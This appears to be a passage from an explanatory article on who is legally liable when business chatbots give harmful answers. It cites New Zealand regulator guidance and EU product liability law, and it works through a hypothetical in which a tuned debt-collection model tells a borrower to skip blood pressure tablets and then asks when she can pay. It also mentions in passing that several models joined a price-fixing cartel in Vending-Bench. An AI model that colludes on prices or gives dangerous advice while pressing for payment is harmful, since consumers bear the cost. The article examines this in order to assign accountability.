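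The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but regulators elsewhere take the same view. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) describes November 18 guidance that businesses are responsible for what their AI tells customers, even if they bought the tool from someone else. The article gives a made-up refund policy as one example. "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility," said Anne Callinan, the Commerce Commission's deputy chair.

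The guidance applies an existing law, New Zealand's Fair Trading Act, under which a business can face a penalty of up to NZ$600,000 for each breach. The regulator also applies its ban on price fixing to algorithms, so a shop could be liable if its agent joined a cartel, as several models did in Vending-Bench.

The regulator also recommends regularly testing chatbots and other tools that customers use. These tests could include questions unrelated to sales.

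### A collections model gives medical advice

Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about Air Canada's own fares. With spillover, the bad answer may have nothing to do with the company's business.

Suppose Niamh, who lives in Cork, owes an Irish lender €900. The lender hired a tuning firm to train an open model on its collection calls, and the lender now also uses the model in its general help chat. In that chat, Niamh writes that money is tight and asks whether she can take her blood pressure tablets every other day to make them last. She gets a reply that this is fine for a few weeks, followed by a question about when she can pay. She follows the advice, ends up in hospital and loses two weeks' wages.

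| Party | What it could be held to | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Niamh | The €900, and lower compensation if she was careless | Whether she ignored a clear warning, for example from her pharmacist |
| The lender | Compensation for negligence, and penalties under consumer law | Whether she could reasonably trust a lender about medicine |
| The tuning firm | Compensation for a defective product, and repayment to the lender under their contract | Whether the tuning made such answers more likely |
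| The developer | Compensation for a defective component | Whether the original model already had the fault |

Niamh's simplest claim is against the lender, since it chose to use the model in its help chat. The lender would probably fail if it blamed the chatbot, as Air Canada did, but it has a better argument than the airline had that relying on the answer was unreasonable. People reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to know the airline's fares, while a court might doubt that anyone should take medical advice from a lender. This kind of claim gets weaker the further an answer is from the company's business, so negligence law may protect people least where spillover is most surprising.

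The bot's question about a payment helps her under consumer law because it connects the bad advice to money she owes. She could argue that the lender misled her into a decision about paying. If the bot had discussed only the tablets, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive probably wouldn't apply, because the answer would have had no commercial purpose. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is a poor fit if the model just got the medicine wrong and wasn't manipulating her. The Act also gives her no claim for compensation. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, which leaves negligence to national law.

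Her claims against the other two firms would rely mainly on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes either the defect or its role in the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it is likely. The directive covers only products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, so her claims would depend on when the lender's bot was released. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help Niamh if the model had instead persuaded her to stop paying her rent and she had lost her home.

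Bad advice may not count as a product defect. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make the Austrian newspaper *Krone* a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a woman who followed it had a toxic skin reaction. The new directive also excludes mere information. But a dangerous answer from a chatbot looks more like a malfunction, because the chatbot's software produces the answer, while a newspaper only carries its articles. The Court has not yet settled this question.

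If the answer does count as a defect, responsibility depends on where the defect came from. A firm that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, and one test is whether the change created a new danger or increased an existing one. Niamh's lawyers could put her question repeatedly to both the tuned model and the original. If the tuned model gives the dangerous answer much more often, the tuning firm could be liable. If the rates are about equal, the fault was there before the tuning, and the developer is the more natural party to sue. The directive lets courts order firms to disclose evidence, so the tuning firm might have to hand over its model.

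A developer that gave its model away may still avoid liability, because the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It isn't clear whether this covers a large company that releases a model for free partly to win customers for its paid services. If it does, the firm that built the model into a commercial product is liable for the defect instead.

After compensating Niamh, the lender could try to recover the money from the tuning firm. Whether it succeeds depends on their contract, which may cap the firm's liability or promise only that the model works for debt collection. A lender that plans to use the model for anything else should ask for a warranty that covers those uses, and for test results to support it. If the lender did the tuning itself, it would have no tuning firm to recover the money from.
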